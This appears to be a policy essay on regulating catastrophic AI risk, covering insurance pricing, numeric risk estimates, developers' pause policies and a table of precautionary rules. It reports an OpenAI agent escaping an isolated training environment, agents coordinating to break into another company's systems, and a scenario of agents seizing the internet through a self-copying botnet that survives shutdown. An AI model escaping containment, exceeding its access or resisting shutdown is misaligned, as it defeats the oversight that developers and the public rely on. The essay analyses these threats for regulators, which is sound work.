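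Insurers are wary of covering AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers need data on the frequency and size of losses to set prices, and that these data are missing for AI. It recommends a federal database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's reporting system. EconoFact likewise reports that insurers often doubt they can cover large AI losses, partly because they have no reliable incident data. A database would help insurers price frequent, moderate losses more than a catastrophe that has never happened.

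Insurance prices deserve attention because underwriters lose money when they underestimate a risk. But this incentive to be accurate is weaker for the largest disasters. Suppose a $240 billion catastrophe has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, for an expected cost of $24 million a year. An insurer with $10 billion to lose would go bankrupt before paying the full amount, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year.

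A government could cover larger losses, and Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory scheme in which the state would indemnify developers and charge them according to risk. But Trout notes that the financial case for such cover doesn't extend to existential risks, because a government couldn't pay for those either.

Insurance prices can cast doubt on a developer's risk estimate. Suppose a developer says that its model has a 1-in-1,000,000 annual chance of causing $1 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $1,000 a year. If every insurer wants $1 million a year to cover it, the price is a thousand times the expected loss. Some of the difference pays for administration, profit and the insurers' dislike of uncertainty, so the true risk could be far below 1 in 1,000, the level at which the expected loss would equal the price. But the developer should have to explain the difference.

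Collman and colleagues want companies to put a number on their uncertainty even if it is a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that readers will mistake such a guess for a measurement. Writing a guess down lets others question it and see whether it changes when the evidence does, but it still only records what somebody believes. It comes closer to knowledge only if separate teams reach similar figures from different evidence, or if events confirm the estimates it is built from. If two teams of underwriters gave 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 for the same scenario, averaging the two figures wouldn't settle whether the system complied with the limit.

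A regulator should require a numeric risk estimate but not treat it as sufficient evidence on its own. If a developer can't defend its guess of 1 in 100,000, it hasn't shown that it meets the limit, though a critic's guess of 1 in 100 doesn't show a breach either.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Anthropic once treated inadequate safeguards as a reason to stop development. According to Collman and colleagues, its original 2023 policy also promised to manage the company's plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. By March 2025 Anthropic had removed that promise, but it still committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place.

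In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment itself. Semafor and Transformer reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic could now make different decisions about two identical models with identical evidence because a rival had caught up in between. The company may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, but the public can't learn from such a rule how much risk is too much.

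OpenAI stopped training its latest models in September 2026, after one of its agents got out of a supposedly isolated training environment. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. This is better than continuing to train during the investigation, because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. But OpenAI decides for itself when it is confident, and it did not say what probability or level of confidence would be enough.

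OpenAI had no accepted probability of catastrophe before the incident either, but that alone hadn't led it to stop training. It stopped because it had evidence that a safeguard had failed.

### Rules between a ban and a study

Several proposals fall between prohibiting all unquantified risks and only studying them. They differ on how plausible the route to harm must be, whether it matters that the harm is irreversible, and what would end a restriction.

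| Rule | How plausible the route must be | Role of irreversibility | What would end the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardiner's worst-case rule | Realistic | None stated, but outcomes must be unacceptable | One of the four conditions no longer holds |
| David Resnik's reasonable measures | Scientifically arguable, even if thought very unlikely | Makes a threat more serious | The measures are no longer effective or proportionate |
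| Alan Randall's risk framework | Credible scientific evidence | Part of judging the threat | Evidence gathered while the measures are in force |
| Affirmative safety (Wasil and colleagues) | None required | None stated | The developer shows that the risk is below the limit |
| Superintelligence statement | None required | None stated | Scientific consensus and public support |

The philosopher Resnik offers the most helpful tests for judging plausibility. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would ask whether a hypothesis is coherent, precise and simple, whether it explains what people have observed, and whether it has precedents or close analogies. These tests don't yield a probability, and a threat can pass them even if the regulator thinks it almost certainly won't happen.

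A regulator should also judge every extinction scenario by the same standard of plausibility. A Breakthrough Journal essay criticises a RAND study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few working warheads, but considered it plausible that AI could secretly make enough greenhouse gas to cause extinction. The essay asks why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry couldn't also make more warheads.

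A table of defaults like the one below could combine evidence and reversibility. Its rows divide evidence into three grades, which is a simplification.

| Evidence for the route to catastrophe | The regulator can undo her permission | She can't undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can say how it would happen | Permit, and keep looking | Permit, with an allowance for unlisted routes |
| A coherent account, but no step demonstrated | Permit while the developer studies the most doubtful step | The developer must show that safeguards block a step |
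| Tests or incidents have demonstrated some steps | The developer must show that safeguards block a step | Refuse until outsiders confirm that safeguards block a step |

Under these defaults, an unquantified risk counts as intolerable only in the bottom right cell, and only until the evidence improves. The allowance in the top right cell still requires a number, which the regulator would have to set as a policy choice.

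Homeland Security News Wire reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI agents working together might seize much of the internet in as little as six months to a year. They would do it with a lasting botnet, a large group of hijacked computers that one controller directs. The Hugging Face break-in had already shown that agents could coordinate and get into an outside company's systems, but not that they could hold on to millions of computers while defenders tried to force them out. The warning therefore belongs in the bottom row of the table, although its most doubtful step remains untested.

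The column is harder to choose. A developer can normally withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so the permission looks reversible. But if the agents could copy themselves to hijacked computers, switching off the original wouldn't stop them. A regulator has to judge whether the permission could still be reversed once the harm has begun.

A developer should be able to obtain the evidence needed to lift a restriction. For the botnet, outsiders might test whether AI agents could keep control of a large simulated network while skilled defenders tried to remove them, and whether the safeguards stopped the agents from gaining that control. The regulator could specify in advance which results would be good enough. Requiring proof that no AI could ever build a botnet would make the restriction permanent.

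Randall would also accept weaker evidence of a threat to justify a restriction that is likely to reveal more about it. Limiting a model to vetted users and recording attempts to misuse it would do that, while blocking it altogether would reveal nothing about how the safeguards work in practice.

A regulator could also give each restriction an end date, so that it lapsed unless she renewed it with reasons. This would protect developers from an official who neglected to read their evidence. End dates would be a mistake for models that anyone can download, because if the regulator missed a deadline, the model could be released and nobody could recall it.
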